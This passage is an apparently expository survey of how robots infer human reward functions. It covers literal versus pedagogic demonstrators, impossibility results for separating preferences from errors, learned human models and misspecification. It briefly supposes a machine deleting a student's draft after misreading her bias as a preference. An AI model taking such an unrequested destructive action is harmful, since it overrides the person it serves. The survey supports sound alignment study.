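If θ is 0.49, a literal human makes two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1. The robot infers that θ is below 0.5 and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each instead, a robot that assumes she is literal infers that θ is exactly 0.5, since only then would one of each be a best choice. It makes 50 of each, worth 50 to her, so she gives up 0.02 on her own turn and gains 4.1 on the robot's.

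The same reasoning applies whenever θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 and 0.55. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the example to prove that an expert demonstration is not always the best response to a robot that expects one.

In another simulation, a person steers a robot around a grid and then leaves it to act alone. Across 500 random reward functions, the robot did better after demonstrations designed to teach than after expert ones. In one case, the expert went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the map, while the teacher visited both areas of high reward. Teaching worked best when the robot modeled the person's choices as moderately noisy, because a near-perfect chooser would act the same way under many reward functions.

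In that simulation the robot still interpreted the demonstrations literally. Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, also have the robot account for the human's teaching. The human chooses by the Boltzmann formula, but her Q-values include the benefit of a better-informed robot. The robot uses those choice probabilities as its likelihood. Her choices depend on how the robot will interpret them, and its interpretation depends on how she chooses, so Fisac and colleagues solve for a choice rule and an interpretation rule that are consistent with each other.

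In one kitchen example, a woman wants soup, but the robot initially expects her to want salad. When she waits at one point, a robot that models her as literal fails to work out that she wants soup. A robot that models her as pedagogic reasons that she would have used that moment to add spinach if she wanted salad, so it switches to soup. In a larger simulation with four recipes and β = 5, the pedagogic human and robot cooked the right meal 97% of the time, compared with 46% for the literal pair. With β = 1, the figures were 29% and 24%, because very noisy actions are poor signals of what the human wants.

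Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues showed how to solve larger games of this kind in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018). In the solutions, the human again taught the robot, and the robot achieved more for her by interpreting her actions as teaching.

These results come from pairs in which the demonstrator and learner share a convention. Real people may follow a different convention or none. Fisac and colleagues give the example of a red button and a blue button used to request a red or a blue object. Pressing the blue button to request the red object works if both parties expect it, but fails every time if only one does.

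### Grass and pavement, level by level

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, ask what happens when the two halves don't fit. They define four roles, each built on the one before. With equal prior probabilities, and with d for a demonstration and r for a reward function, the formulas are:

- Literal human: P(d | r) ∝ exp(r(d))
- Literal robot: P(r | d) ∝ the literal human's P(d | r)
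- Pedagogic human: P(d | r) ∝ the literal robot's P(r | d)
- Pedagogic robot: P(r | d) ∝ the pedagogic human's P(d | r)

Fisac and colleagues call the last of these a pragmatic robot. The list could continue with a human who teaches the pedagogic robot, and so on.

In Milli and Dragan's illustration, a robot knows that it may use the pavement and is trying to learn whether it may also walk on the grass. The following numbers assume that the two routes are equally long, that the robot starts with a 50% probability that the grass is allowed, and that nobody walks on forbidden grass.

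If the grass is allowed, the literal human has no preference between the routes and takes each half the time. If it is forbidden, she always takes the pavement. A literal robot that sees her on the grass infers that the grass is allowed. If it sees her on the pavement, it raises the probability that the grass is forbidden to 1/(1 + 0.5), or 67%.

A pedagogic human who wants to convey that grass is allowed considers what the literal robot would infer from her path. The probability it would assign to grass being allowed is 1 if she walked on the grass and 1/3 if she walked on the pavement. She chooses in proportion to these probabilities, so she takes the grass 75% of the time and the pavement 25%. The pedagogic robot expects this, so when it sees her on the pavement, it raises the probability that grass is forbidden to 1/(1 + 0.25), or 80%. One more round of the recursion would raise it to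 86%.

The literal robot assumes that a person who is allowed on the grass could easily have taken the pavement by chance. The pedagogic robot instead treats her staying off the grass as a message, much as the robot with the off switch treated silence as approval. If she wasn't trying to communicate anything, the pedagogic robot infers too much from her route.

The table gives the average log loss for each pair, compared with 0.69 for a robot that saw nothing.

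| | Literal robot | Pedagogic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Literal human | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| Pedagogic human | 0.34 | 0.31 |

In Milli and Dragan's version, the pedagogic human is a more determined teacher, who always walks on the grass if it is allowed. A pedagogic robot that sees someone on the pavement is therefore certain that grass is forbidden. If the human is instead literal and grass is allowed, the robot will half the time be certain, wrongly, that it is forbidden.

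### The payoff ranking and its proof

Milli and Dragan proved that the order in the table holds in every game in which the human and the robot share a payoff. Let H₀ and H₁ be the literal and pedagogic human, R₀ and R₁ the literal and pedagogic robot, and U their joint payoff, which could be the reward they earn or the accuracy of the robot's inference. Then

U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁)

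The proof takes one line for each inequality:

1. R₁ is the best response to H₁, so R₀ can't do better with H₁.
2. H₁ does at least as well with R₀ as H₀ does.
3. R₀ is the best response to H₀, so R₁ can't do better with H₀.

The proof assumes that each robot responds perfectly to the human it expects. It doesn't require the human to be an ideal teacher, only that her attempt to teach the literal robot leave the pair at least as well off as if she had just done the task.

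A literal robot with a pedagogic human therefore does at least as well as a pedagogic robot with a literal human. Milli and Dragan conclude that assuming a literal human is safer. Their proof allows ties, although they write that the second pair always does worse. In the grass example, the two robots always name the same reward function if each only has to name the more probable one.

The comparison also changes the human along with the robot, but a designer can choose only the robot. The ranking does guarantee that the literal robot has the better worst case. Which robot is better on average depends on how many people teach. In the grass example, the pedagogic robot does about 0.037 worse than the literal robot with a literal human and about 0.027 better with a pedagogic one, so it does better on average if more than 57% of people are pedagogic.

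### The literal robot with real teachers

Milli and Dragan tested the robots on the coloured-tile demonstrations that Ho and colleagues had collected from 60 participants. They counted how often the reward function each robot rated most probable, out of the eight candidates, was the true one.

Their pedagogic human earned the ordinary reward plus a bonus:

bonus = κ × (rise in the literal robot's probability for the true reward function)

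The bonus applies at every step, and κ sets how much the demonstrator cares about teaching. The model and its settings come from Ho, Littman and Cushman (2018), *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations*, who chose the settings that best matched how people demonstrated. The pedagogic robot therefore had about as good a model of teaching as was available at the time.

As the ranking predicts, the pedagogic robot did significantly worse with people who were just doing the task than the literal robot did with people who were teaching. But the literal robot was also slightly more accurate than the pedagogic robot with people who were teaching, which contradicts the first inequality, although this difference was not significant. The pedagogic robot therefore lacked the advantage it was designed to have with human teachers, though it had that advantage with simulated teachers who followed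 the model exactly.

Milli and Dragan suspected that some of the participants they had asked to teach weren't teaching. The literal model was a better fit for 89.7% of the participants who were just doing the task, but the pedagogic model was a better fit for only 70.0% of those asked to teach. When they simulated a group in which 70% taught and 30% didn't, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's accuracy hardly changed.

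They also tried a model in which each person switches between literal and pedagogic behavior from step to step. An even mixture fit the teachers best as a group, but individuals varied widely. Adding even 1% of one model to the other predicted the teachers' actions far better than either model alone, probably because each pure model gives almost zero probability to some of the actions people took, and a little of the other model is enough to prevent that.

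Mixed behaviour explains part of the failure. But in the simulations the pedagogic robot was still ahead of the literal one at 90%, so something else must explain the rest of the lead it lost with real people. Milli and Dragan attribute this to unknown ways in which people depart from the model, and argue that the literal robot is more robust to them, but this account describes the result more than it explains it. The swerving in the first experiment by Ho and colleagues is one teaching habit that their formula doesn't predict, but nobody has shown that such habits caused the robot's errors.

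### A better predictor can be a worse basis for inference

Giving the pedagogic robot a more accurate human model didn't improve its inferences. Milli and Dragan tested this with the mixture, which predicted people's actions much better. They then proved that a model can predict behaviour better and still lead to worse inferences about what people want.

The original example is abstract, but it works just as well in a kitchen. Of nine people who come in, three want tea and six want coffee. A robot sees each person take one action, and two models assign different probabilities to the coffee drinkers' actions.

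| | Takes the teapot | Fills the kettle | Grinds beans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tea drinkers observed | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Coffee drinkers observed | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Both models, if she wants tea | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Model A, if she wants coffee | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Model B, if he wants coffee | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

The predictive likelihood is the probability that a model assigns to the nine actions, given what each person wants. It is (2/3)⁶ × (1/3)³, or 0.0033, for model A and (2/3)⁴ × (1/3)⁵, or 0.0008, for model B. Model A therefore predicts the actions better, with a likelihood four times as high.

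The inferential likelihood is the probability that the robot gives to what the nine people really wanted after seeing what they did. Milli and Dragan assume that it starts at 50% for each drink. The teapot and the beans settle the matter under both models, so only the three people who filled the kettle count. Model A leaves each of them at 50%, which gives (1/2)³ = 0.125. Model B gives coffee a probability of 2/3. One of the three wanted tea and two wanted coffee, so the result is (1/3) × (2/3)² = 0.148, and model B is the better basis for inference. (The paper prints the exponent as 3, which would give 0.099 and reverse the conclusion.)

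Model A matches the observed frequencies exactly but loses because the robot started with the wrong prior. Twice as many people wanted coffee as tea, but the robot gave coffee a prior of 50%, and model B happens to make up for that by exaggerating how often coffee drinkers fill the kettle. If the robot starts with the right prior of two thirds for coffee, model A also scores 0.148 and model B drops to 0.128.

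Even without a wrong prior, a model can predict choices better than another and still be worse for inferring reward. Suppose everyone uses the blue mug. One model predicts this almost perfectly but treats the teapot and the coffee grinder as equally likely whatever a person wants. Another gives the blue mug only a 10% chance but correctly predicts that 90% of tea drinkers reach for the teapot and 90% of coffee drinkers for the grinder. When a tea drinker takes the teapot and the blue mug, the first model gave this a probability of about 50% and the second only 9%. Yet inference with the first model reveals nothing about what she wants, while the second gives a 90% probability that it is tea. Much the same happened with Laidlaw and Dragan's cooks, where a model with no information about reward scored well by predicting that players would stand still.

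A designer could instead choose the model that gives the best inferences on tasks with known rewards. Milli and Dragan note that this is harder to compute, because fitting the model then requires the denominator of Bayes' rule, which sums over every candidate reward function.

### When a literal robot can't be corrected

The strongest recent argument for the pedagogic robot concerns control. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026) describes a person and a robot building one of two shapes from blocks. Two blocks are in place, and the person and the robot will each add one more. One shape needs both new blocks at the side, and the other needs one at the side and one on top, in either order.

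She wants both at the side, so she puts hers there. Someone who wanted the other shape would have done the same half the time. If b is the robot's prior for her shape, a literal robot's posterior is therefore at most

2b/(1 + b)

however rational it takes her to be. With b = 50% this is 67%, the same figure as for the pavement. With b = 20% it is only 33%, so the robot puts its block on top and builds the wrong shape. Starting on top herself would be no use either, since her shape has no block there. Whenever b is below one third, she has no move that gets her what she wants.

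A pedagogic robot expects people who want the other shape to start on top, because that signal is clearer and they lose nothing by using it, so it takes a block at the side as a request for her shape. Lazarski and Fisac prove that in games like this, where every goal has its own signal and no signal reduces the reward, one round of such reasoning gives the best possible result for perfectly rational players. They argue that the pedagogic robot gives people more control even if its model of them is inaccurate, because it responds more strongly to what people do.

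How much this helps depends on whether people teach. Suppose 20% of people want both blocks at the side and the robot's prior is right. A literal robot then builds the correct shape 80% of the time, whether or not people teach. A pedagogic robot is always correct with perfect teachers but only 60% of the time with literal humans, because half of those who want the other shape also start at the side. The pedagogic robot is therefore correct more often only if more than half of people teach. However, someone who gets the wrong shape from it can start on top next time, whereas the 20% who want both blocks at the side have no way to get that shape from the literal robot.

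The robot's certainty also requires a nearly perfect teacher. If each correct block is worth 1, each wrong one is worth −1, and both players have β = 1, Lazarski and Fisac's formulas raise the probability of the teacher's shape from 20% to only 31%, and the robot still gets it wrong. If the teacher's β is 5, the probability reaches 71%. Lazarski and Fisac tested the method only in simulation.

### Later tests of teachers and learners

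Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani (2022), in *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments*, used artificial agents to compare all four pairings. A simulated robot arm had to infer which of 35 arrangements of three blocks a teacher was demonstrating, and then build it. The score is the arm's accuracy at inferring the arrangement multiplied by its accuracy at building it.

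| Teacher and learner | 100 demonstrations per goal | 1,000 demonstrations per goal |
|---|---|---|
| Naive teacher, literal learner | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| Pedagogical teacher, literal learner | 0.31 | 0.76 |
| Naive teacher, pragmatic learner | 0.52 | 0.73 |
| Pedagogical teacher, pragmatic learner | 0.62 | 0.82 |

With 100 demonstrations, the pragmatic learner did much better than the literal one even when the teacher was naive. This result is compatible with Milli and Dragan's ranking because "pragmatic" means something else here. This learner practised acting in ways that made its own goals easy to recognise. It had no model of the teacher, so it couldn't make the mistake that Milli and Dragan warn about, which is to assume that a naive teacher is sending signals.

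That mistake does occur with language. *When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026) gave language models instructions that left out a detail. The models could safely infer the detail from context with one speaker, but feedback showed that doing so often led to errors with another, who spoke literally. A GPT model relied on context 98% of the time with the first speaker and 79% with the literal one. A Gemini model went from 89% to 70%, and a Claude model stayed at 92%. Some people also kept relying on context with the literal speaker and only became less confident. These figures may not carry over to demonstrations, because listeners have good reason to expect hints in instructions.

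None of these studies repeats Milli and Dragan's comparison with new demonstrations from people. The evidence about which robot does better with real teachers still comes from a single task with coloured tiles, where people gave up little by teaching and the robot had only eight reward functions to choose from.

Milli and Dragan suggested another approach, which is to keep the robot simple and help the person teach it. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, do this by having the robot say what it is unsure about. If someone's demonstrations always keep a cup at the same height but pass a laptop at very different distances, the robot concludes that it has learned about height but not about the laptop. It explains this in plain language and asks for a demonstration that deals with the laptop. The robot recovered the reward function significantly better with these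 requests than with random ones. Because it has asked for the demonstration, it also no longer has to guess whether the person is teaching.

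## Learning the human model from data

In the models so far, a designer chose the form of human error, even when the parameters were fitted to data. This is risky. The pedagogic robot, for example, lost its advantage with real teachers, who departed from its model in ways nobody had anticipated. An observer could instead try to learn the whole human model from records of behaviour. But Armstrong and Mindermann proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that no amount of behaviour is enough to distinguish people's preferences from their errors.

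### One routine, three explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann represent a person as a reward function and a human model that turns any reward function into a policy. They assume that the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, which no real observer does. The observer therefore has nothing left to learn by watching and only has to find a human model and a reward function that together produce the person's policy.

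Suppose a woman always takes cake over fruit and the lift over the stairs. At least three pairs fit:

| Explanation | Her reward function | How she chooses | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | Cake 1, fruit 0; lift 1, stairs 0 | Takes the option with the highest reward | Cake, lift |
| Always wrong | Cake −1, fruit 0; lift −1, stairs 0 | Takes the option with the lowest reward | Cake, lift |
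| No wants | 0 for everything | Follows a fixed list: cake, lift | Cake, lift |

A machine that served her would bring cake under the first explanation and fruit under the second. Under the third, it wouldn't matter what the machine brought.

The same trick works for any policy and any reward function. The observer can pair the reward function with a human model that ignores rewards and always produces the observed policy. Without an assumption about the human model, the human's behaviour therefore rules out no reward function.

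This leaves the machine with no safe choice. If rewards can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, a machine that always brings cake could lose 2, because cake might be worth −1 to her and fruit 1. Choosing by coin toss reduces the worst expected loss to 1, and no other rule does better. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem from Everitt and colleagues (2017) to show that, in general, whatever the machine does, some reward function gives it at least half of the largest possible loss.

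Watching her in new environments can't distinguish the first two explanations, because they make the same predictions everywhere, though it can help with other ambiguities in reward inference. A post titled *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares this to two physical theories with identical predictions. No data can change their relative probability, and physicists can ignore the difference because either theory will do for making predictions. The difference matters for a machine that acts on someone's wants, because the two explanations call for opposite actions.

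### Why the simplest explanation isn't the right one

Scientists often choose the simplest of several theories that fit equally well, and the theory that a woman wants fruit but always errs sounds contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann measured the simplicity of a pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it.

Let p be the true human model and R the true reward function, so that p(R) is her policy. Define −p as the human model that flips the sign of whatever reward function it receives and then applies p. Then

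(−p)(−R) = p(R)

The program for the reversed pair is the program for the true pair with two minus signs added, so we can't distinguish what the person wants from its opposite by preferring the simpler program.

The other two explanations in the table are also about as simple as any pair can be. Adding one line that applies the human model to the reward function turns any program for a pair into a program for her policy, so no program for a pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for her policy. A few extra lines turn that shortest program into a program for a pair in which she wants nothing, or for one in which she perfectly maximises a reward of 1 for doing whatever she does.

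The pair of human model and reward function that the observer is looking for must separate a person's wants from her errors, and Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this takes extra information. People disagree about which is which. In one study they cite, Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. In another, people disagreed about which answers to a puzzle about gambles were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Specifying any one answer to such questions makes the program that describes the pair longer. If a prior halves the probability of a pair for each extra bit, 20 extra bits make the sensible pair about a million times less probable than a pair that gives her no wants.

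This last step is a conjecture, as Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge, because nobody can define a sensible pair precisely enough to measure its length. The reversal doesn't depend on the conjecture, because the opposite of a sensible pair is almost as short as the pair itself, however long that is.

One could design a programming language in which the sensible pair has a one-letter name, but only by already knowing that pair. Counting the program's running time as well as its length does not help either. Some people have suggested requiring the human model and the reward function to be about equally complex. This rule would exclude all three pairs in the table, but it would still allow an observer to explain half of her behaviour with a fixed list and the other half with perfect choice.

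### Assumptions that behaviour can't supply

People often agree when they judge each other's wants and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions, beyond a preference for simple explanations, about which wants are likely and what counts as a roughly sensible choice. They call these normative assumptions and compare the problem to David Hume's point that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is.

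Some of these assumptions are easy to accept, such as that people usually do better than chance at getting what they want. This rules out the possibility that the woman at the counter secretly wants fruit and stairs every time. However, it doesn't distinguish someone who loves fruit but often gives in to a display of cake from someone who just likes cake, because both may do reasonably well overall.

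An observer might do better by looking at how a person reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand that only one unlikely hand could beat, but Bob is betting as if he has it. She calls, matching his bet so that both players show their cards. Calling makes sense if she wants money and judges from the odds that she will probably win. It also makes sense if she has the exact opposite goal, to flatter Bob by letting him win a large pot, and judges from his confidence that he has the better hand.

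They then write two short programs that Alice could be running. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 50%. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below 50%. Someone reading the program could tell which goal she had only if the variable labelled as her chance of winning really stands for that. Brains have no such labels, so an observer with a complete brain scan would still have to work out what each signal meant.

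### A learned planner

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested how much an observer can learn with only weak assumptions. In their example, a student starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after a series of late nights. She underestimated the work, but an observer who assumes hyperbolic discounting might infer that she enjoys writing at night. A machine acting on this inference might delete her draft so that she could write it again.

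"On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference" (Shah et al., 2019) assumes that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks. It also assumes either that the observer knows her reward function in some of the tasks or that she is close to optimal.

The human model is a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and returns a probability for every action in every square. Its layers imitate ten rounds of the Bellman update, but with adjustable weights, so it can also learn to plan badly. Shah and colleagues use the network in two ways:

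1. To learn the human model, they hold the reward functions fixed and adjust the network until its actions match the person's.
2. To infer a reward function, they hold the network fixed and adjust the rewards until its actions match the person's.

Algorithm 1 first learns the human model from tasks with known rewards, then infers the rewards in the remaining tasks. Reddy and colleagues had earlier used known goals in the same way to learn people's beliefs about a game's controls, but in Algorithm 1 the network has to learn the person's whole method of planning.

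Algorithm 2 works without known rewards. It first trains the network to imitate a simulated perfect planner and uses it to make a first guess at the rewards. It then adjusts the network and the rewards together to fit the person's behaviour. Starting close to perfect planning steers the search away from explanations in which the person wants the opposite of what she pursues.

### What the learned planner gained

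Shah and colleagues simulated 12 demonstrators in 14-by-14 mazes where seven squares carried a reward or a penalty. One planned perfectly. Two discounted hyperbolically, one Naive and the other Sophisticated. One was short-sighted, one overestimated the chance that each move would have its most likely result, and one underestimated it. The other six planned in the same ways, but with Boltzmann noise added.

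Each algorithm learned from 8,000 of a demonstrator's policies. Algorithm 1 also received the rewards for 7,000 of them and had to infer the rewards for the other 1,000. For comparison, Shah and colleagues trained the same network to imitate a perfect or a Boltzmann chooser instead of the real demonstrator. The table shows how much of the maximum reward a machine earned by planning with the inferred rewards.

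| Human model | Six demonstrators without noise | Six demonstrators with noise | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, assumes perfect choice | 86.6% | 47.4% | 67.0% |
| Network, assumes Boltzmann choice | 74.6% | 84.8% | 79.7% |
| Network, Algorithm 1 (some known rewards) | 86.6% | 92.5% | 89.5% |
| Network, Algorithm 2 (near-optimal start) | 87.0% | 85.8% | 86.4% |
| Exact planner, no network | 95.8% | 48.1% | 71.9% |

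Learning the human model scored 9.8 percentage points higher than assuming Boltzmann choice with known rewards (Algorithm 1) and 6.7 points higher without them (Algorithm 2). Most of this gain came from learning how noisy the demonstrator was. A designer who knew only whether there was noise could have picked the better of the two fixed models each time and averaged 85.7%, almost as high as Algorithm 2. Learning the biases themselves clearly helped only Algorithm 1, mainly with the two noisy hyperbolic discounters. It scored over 98% with both, while the Boltzmann assumption scored 77% and 75%.

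Shah and colleagues attribute the modest gains to the network's poor planning. When they replaced the network with an exact calculation for the perfect demonstrator, the machine earned 98.1% of the maximum reward, compared with 86.9% for Algorithm 1. They conclude that the benefit of learning a person's biases is "dwarfed" by the loss from planning with a network. This is true of the demonstrators without noise, for whom the exact planner did well even though five of the six were biased. With noise it did very badly, scoring under 9% for two of the demonstrators. They didn't test an exact planner with the right amount of noise, which would have been a fairer comparison.

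They also tried learning the network and the rewards together without the near-optimal start. This version predicted every demonstrator's actions in new mazes better than any other version did. For the perfect demonstrator, for example, its accuracy was 72%, compared with 64% for Algorithm 2. But the machine earned only 2.6% of the maximum reward. This is an extreme case of the gap that Milli and Dragan found between predicting people and inferring what they want. It is also expected from the impossibility result, since nothing in the data favoured the true rewards over others that fitted equally well.

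These experiments all used programs with one fixed bias each and thousands of recorded policies. No real person will provide 7,000 examples with known rewards. Shah and colleagues also doubt that people have the same bias in every task, since people often use different rules of thumb in different areas. It was also easy to score well in the mazes, because a machine that found the best square and stayed there could earn nearly the maximum reward even if it was wrong about everything else.

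### A model trained on ten million choices

Pooling data from many people provides enough to train a model. For *Centaur* (2024), Binz, Akata and colleagues collected 160 psychology experiments with 60,092 participants and 10,681,650 choices, and wrote out each participant's session as text. They then trained Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, to predict the participants' responses but not the rest of the text. They adjusted only added parameters, equal to 0.15% of the original number. Nature published the work in 2025 as *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*.

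In Binz and colleagues' comparison, Centaur predicted new participants' choices better than specialised psychological models in all but one experiment. On average, it assigned about 14% more probability to the choices people made. The comparison somewhat favours Centaur, because each specialised model used a single set of parameters for everyone, while Centaur could adjust to each participant using the earlier choices in the text.

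The model also handled some changes to the experiments. Its training data included games with two slot machines but none with three. In a game with three, it gave people's choices a typical probability of 66%, compared with 38% for a specialised model fitted to a two-machine game. In another test, it predicted people's moves in economic games with 64% accuracy but an artificial player's moves with only 35% accuracy, which suggests that it had learned something specific to people.

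Most of the participants came from Western, educated and relatively rich populations, and the text contains little information about how individuals differ. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) raises theoretical objections to inferring from the model's good predictions that it works like a human mind. If the model reaches the same choices through a different process, its predictions could fail in situations unlike the experiments, such as decisions about a career or a marriage.

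Binz and colleagues also used Centaur to improve a model that people can read. Participants had chosen between two products after seeing ratings from four experts, some more reliable than others. The researchers gave the records to another language model, which generated the hypothesis that people pick the product with more good ratings and let the most reliable expert break ties. They then looked at the choices that Centaur predicted well and this rule did not, and found that people had followed a more reliable expert against the majority. They replaced the rule with a weighted mix of the two strategies, a short formula that fitted the choices as well as Centaur did. Shah and colleagues had called for this kind of middle ground between learned models and known biases.

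### Language models expect people to be rational

A language model without such training predicts people's choices poorly. In *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) asked five models to predict people's choices between gambles. They used 9,831 problems, each of which at least 15 people had answered. A typical problem offers a choice between a guaranteed $5 and a gamble on a larger sum. They define a purely rational chooser as one who takes whichever option pays more on average.

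People's choices had a correlation of 0.48 with this rule. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step before answering, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the rule and only 0.61 with people's choices. The more capable models in the test predicted more rational choices from people than the less capable models did. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to predict the choices of monkeys instead, its predictions were less rational and closer to the people's choices.

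An observer with this human model would mistake cautious people's ordinary dislike of risk for a sign of how little they value money. If someone takes a certain $5 over a 60% chance of $10, the observer has to conclude that $10 is worth less than 1.67 times as much to her as $5.

Liu and colleagues also tested how language models infer preferences from choices. They showed the models 47 choices between bags of sweets and asked which ones gave more evidence that the chooser liked a particular sweet. For example, someone who takes that sweet over a bag of two others probably likes it more than someone who takes it over one other. GPT-4o's ranking of the choices correlated at 0.97 with the ranking people gave in an earlier experiment. People's ranking also closely followed a model in which others choose rationally. So people overestimate how rational others are, and the language models do too.

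This weakens a common test of reward inference, checking whether a method agrees with human judges, as Evans and colleagues did with the donut shop and the café. A language model could agree with the judges almost perfectly and still have a wrong model of how people choose. Liu and colleagues ran their inference experiments in the spring of 2024, so the correlations may not hold for current models. Training on human choices, as Binz and colleagues did, directly addresses the poor predictions.

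### From predicting choices to inferring wants

A limited literature search found no study that infers reward functions by inverting Centaur or a similar model trained on a large collection of human choices. Inverting Centaur should be possible in principle. It has no separate input for a reward function, but the description of an experiment can include what each option is worth. For the snack counter, the observer could write one description in which fruit earns two points and cake one, and another with the points swapped. He would then use Centaur to calculate the probability of the woman's seven cakes and three fruits under each description, and apply Bayes' rule.

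If displays had often tempted the people in the training data into choosing cake, Centaur might predict choices much as the second human model at the counter did. The observer would then conclude that she prefers fruit, even though no designer thought to include the display's influence.

The closest existing work, *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025), leaves out the human model. It uses examples of behaviour with known rewards to train a network to predict the reward of any given state directly from someone's trajectories. The designer doesn't have to describe how people plan or list the features that a reward function may depend on, but must choose which states to train the network on, because it learns to be accurate only on states like those.

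Economists also estimate more from data. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) allows flexible models of behaviour, rewards and the environment. It also points out that some conclusions need no convention about the zero point of reward, because they are the same for every reward function that fits the choices. But which reward functions fit depends on the assumption that people maximise reward plus a Gumbel-distributed term. Without that assumption, every reward function fits again, and the observer can't even conclude that the woman prefers cake to fruit.

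Data with known rewards avoid this problem only if people adopt the announced rewards as their own, which Ghosal and colleagues also had to assume when they measured β. Suppose fruit earns an extra point, but someone takes cake because they like it more than the extra point. They made no mistake, but a model trained on the announced points would learn that people who want fruit are easily tempted by cake. An observer who used that model would then underestimate how much other people like cake. The experimenter could measure how strongly cake attracts people by raising the points for fruit until they stopped taking cake. This wouldn't show whether they prefer cake or are tempted by it, since they could switch to fruit at the same number of points in either case.

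## How much error in the human model reward inference can tolerate

Every human model is wrong about some people, even one trained on ten million choices. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that a complete account of how preferences lead to behaviour would settle many of the main questions in cognitive science and behavioural psychology. Designers therefore need to know whether a small error in the human model (a misspecification) causes only a small error in the inferred reward function. Skalse and Abate argue that it can cause a very large one. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more hopeful and conclude that inferred rewards improve as human models do.

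### Two standards for a good enough reward function

In 2023, Skalse and Abate worked out which errors in a human model still let an observer infer a good enough reward function. Their observer has unlimited data, so he knows exactly how often the person takes each action in each state. He looks for a reward function that would produce this behaviour under his human model. If the model is wrong, the reward function he finds may differ from the true one.

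The weaker standard requires the inferred and the true reward function to have the same optimal policies, so that a machine that plans perfectly does equally well with either. The stricter standard requires them to rank all policies in the same order. The full ranking matters when the machine can't follow the best policy, for instance because the cake has sold out and the machine has to bring the next best thing.

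Skalse and Abate proved that two reward functions rank all policies identically exactly when some combination of three kinds of change can turn one into the other. The first multiplies every reward by the same positive number. The second, potential shaping, adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where Φ gives each state a number. The person therefore gives back whatever she gained by entering a state when she leaves it. The third shifts reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the action's average reward.

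### Which errors each model tolerates

| Assumed human model | True behaviour that still gives the right optimal policies | True behaviour that still gives the right ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect choice | No other behaviour | None, even if the model is right |
| Boltzmann | Any rule that gives every action some chance and the best actions the highest chance | Boltzmann with a different β |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple description | Maximum causal entropy with a different weight on randomness |

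With only two options, inference with the Boltzmann model seems to tolerate large errors about how the human chooses. Suppose cake is worth 3 to a woman and fruit 2, and she takes cake 60% of the time. An observer who assumes β = 1 infers that she values cake more by log(60/40), or 0.41, when the true gap is 1. He underestimates the gap but still ranks cake above fruit, and with two options that is enough to rank all policies correctly. This agrees with the theorem, because any rule that favours the better of two options matches the Boltzmann formula for some β (here 0.41).

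With a third option, the observer can meet one standard and fail the other. Suppose she can also choose a yoghurt worth 0, and she takes cake 60% of the time, yoghurt 25% and fruit 15%. He still brings her cake, so he has the right optimal policy, but when the cake runs out he brings yoghurt instead of fruit. He can go wrong even if her frequencies have the right order. If she takes cake 60% of the time, fruit 30% and yoghurt 10%, he infers that cake is worth 1.79 more than yoghurt and fruit 1.10 more, when the true gaps are 3 and 2. He then thinks a 64% chance of cake and a 36% chance of yoghurt is better than a certain fruit, though for her it is slightly worse.

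Perfect choice can't recover the ranking, because someone who always takes cake provides no evidence about how she ranks fruit against yoghurt. The maximum causal entropy model and the ordinary Boltzmann model aren't interchangeable either, as shown by the walker who chooses between a plain path and a second junction with exits worth 3 and 1. If the plain path is instead worth 3.05, it is her best choice, but under maximum causal entropy with β = 1 the junction has a soft value of 3.13, so she heads there 52% of the time. An observer who interprets her choices with the ordinary Boltzmann formula concludes that the junction is better. Acting on that mistake would lower her reward by only 0.05, but it counts as a failure under a yes-or-no standard.

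The Boltzmann result gives designers some reassurance that reward inference can tolerate errors in β, and carelessness that still leaves the best action the most common one. That reassurance does not extend to temptation or procrastination. For example, someone who prefers fruit but takes cake on most days because it is on display does not meet even the weaker standard that the best action be the most common.

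### A slightly wrong discount factor

The observer also has to assume a discount factor γ and the transition probabilities that the person had in mind. Skalse and Abate (2023) proved that the standard models guarantee the right optimal policies only if both are exactly right. They presumed that nearly right values would lead to similar policies, but *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) showed that this isn't guaranteed.

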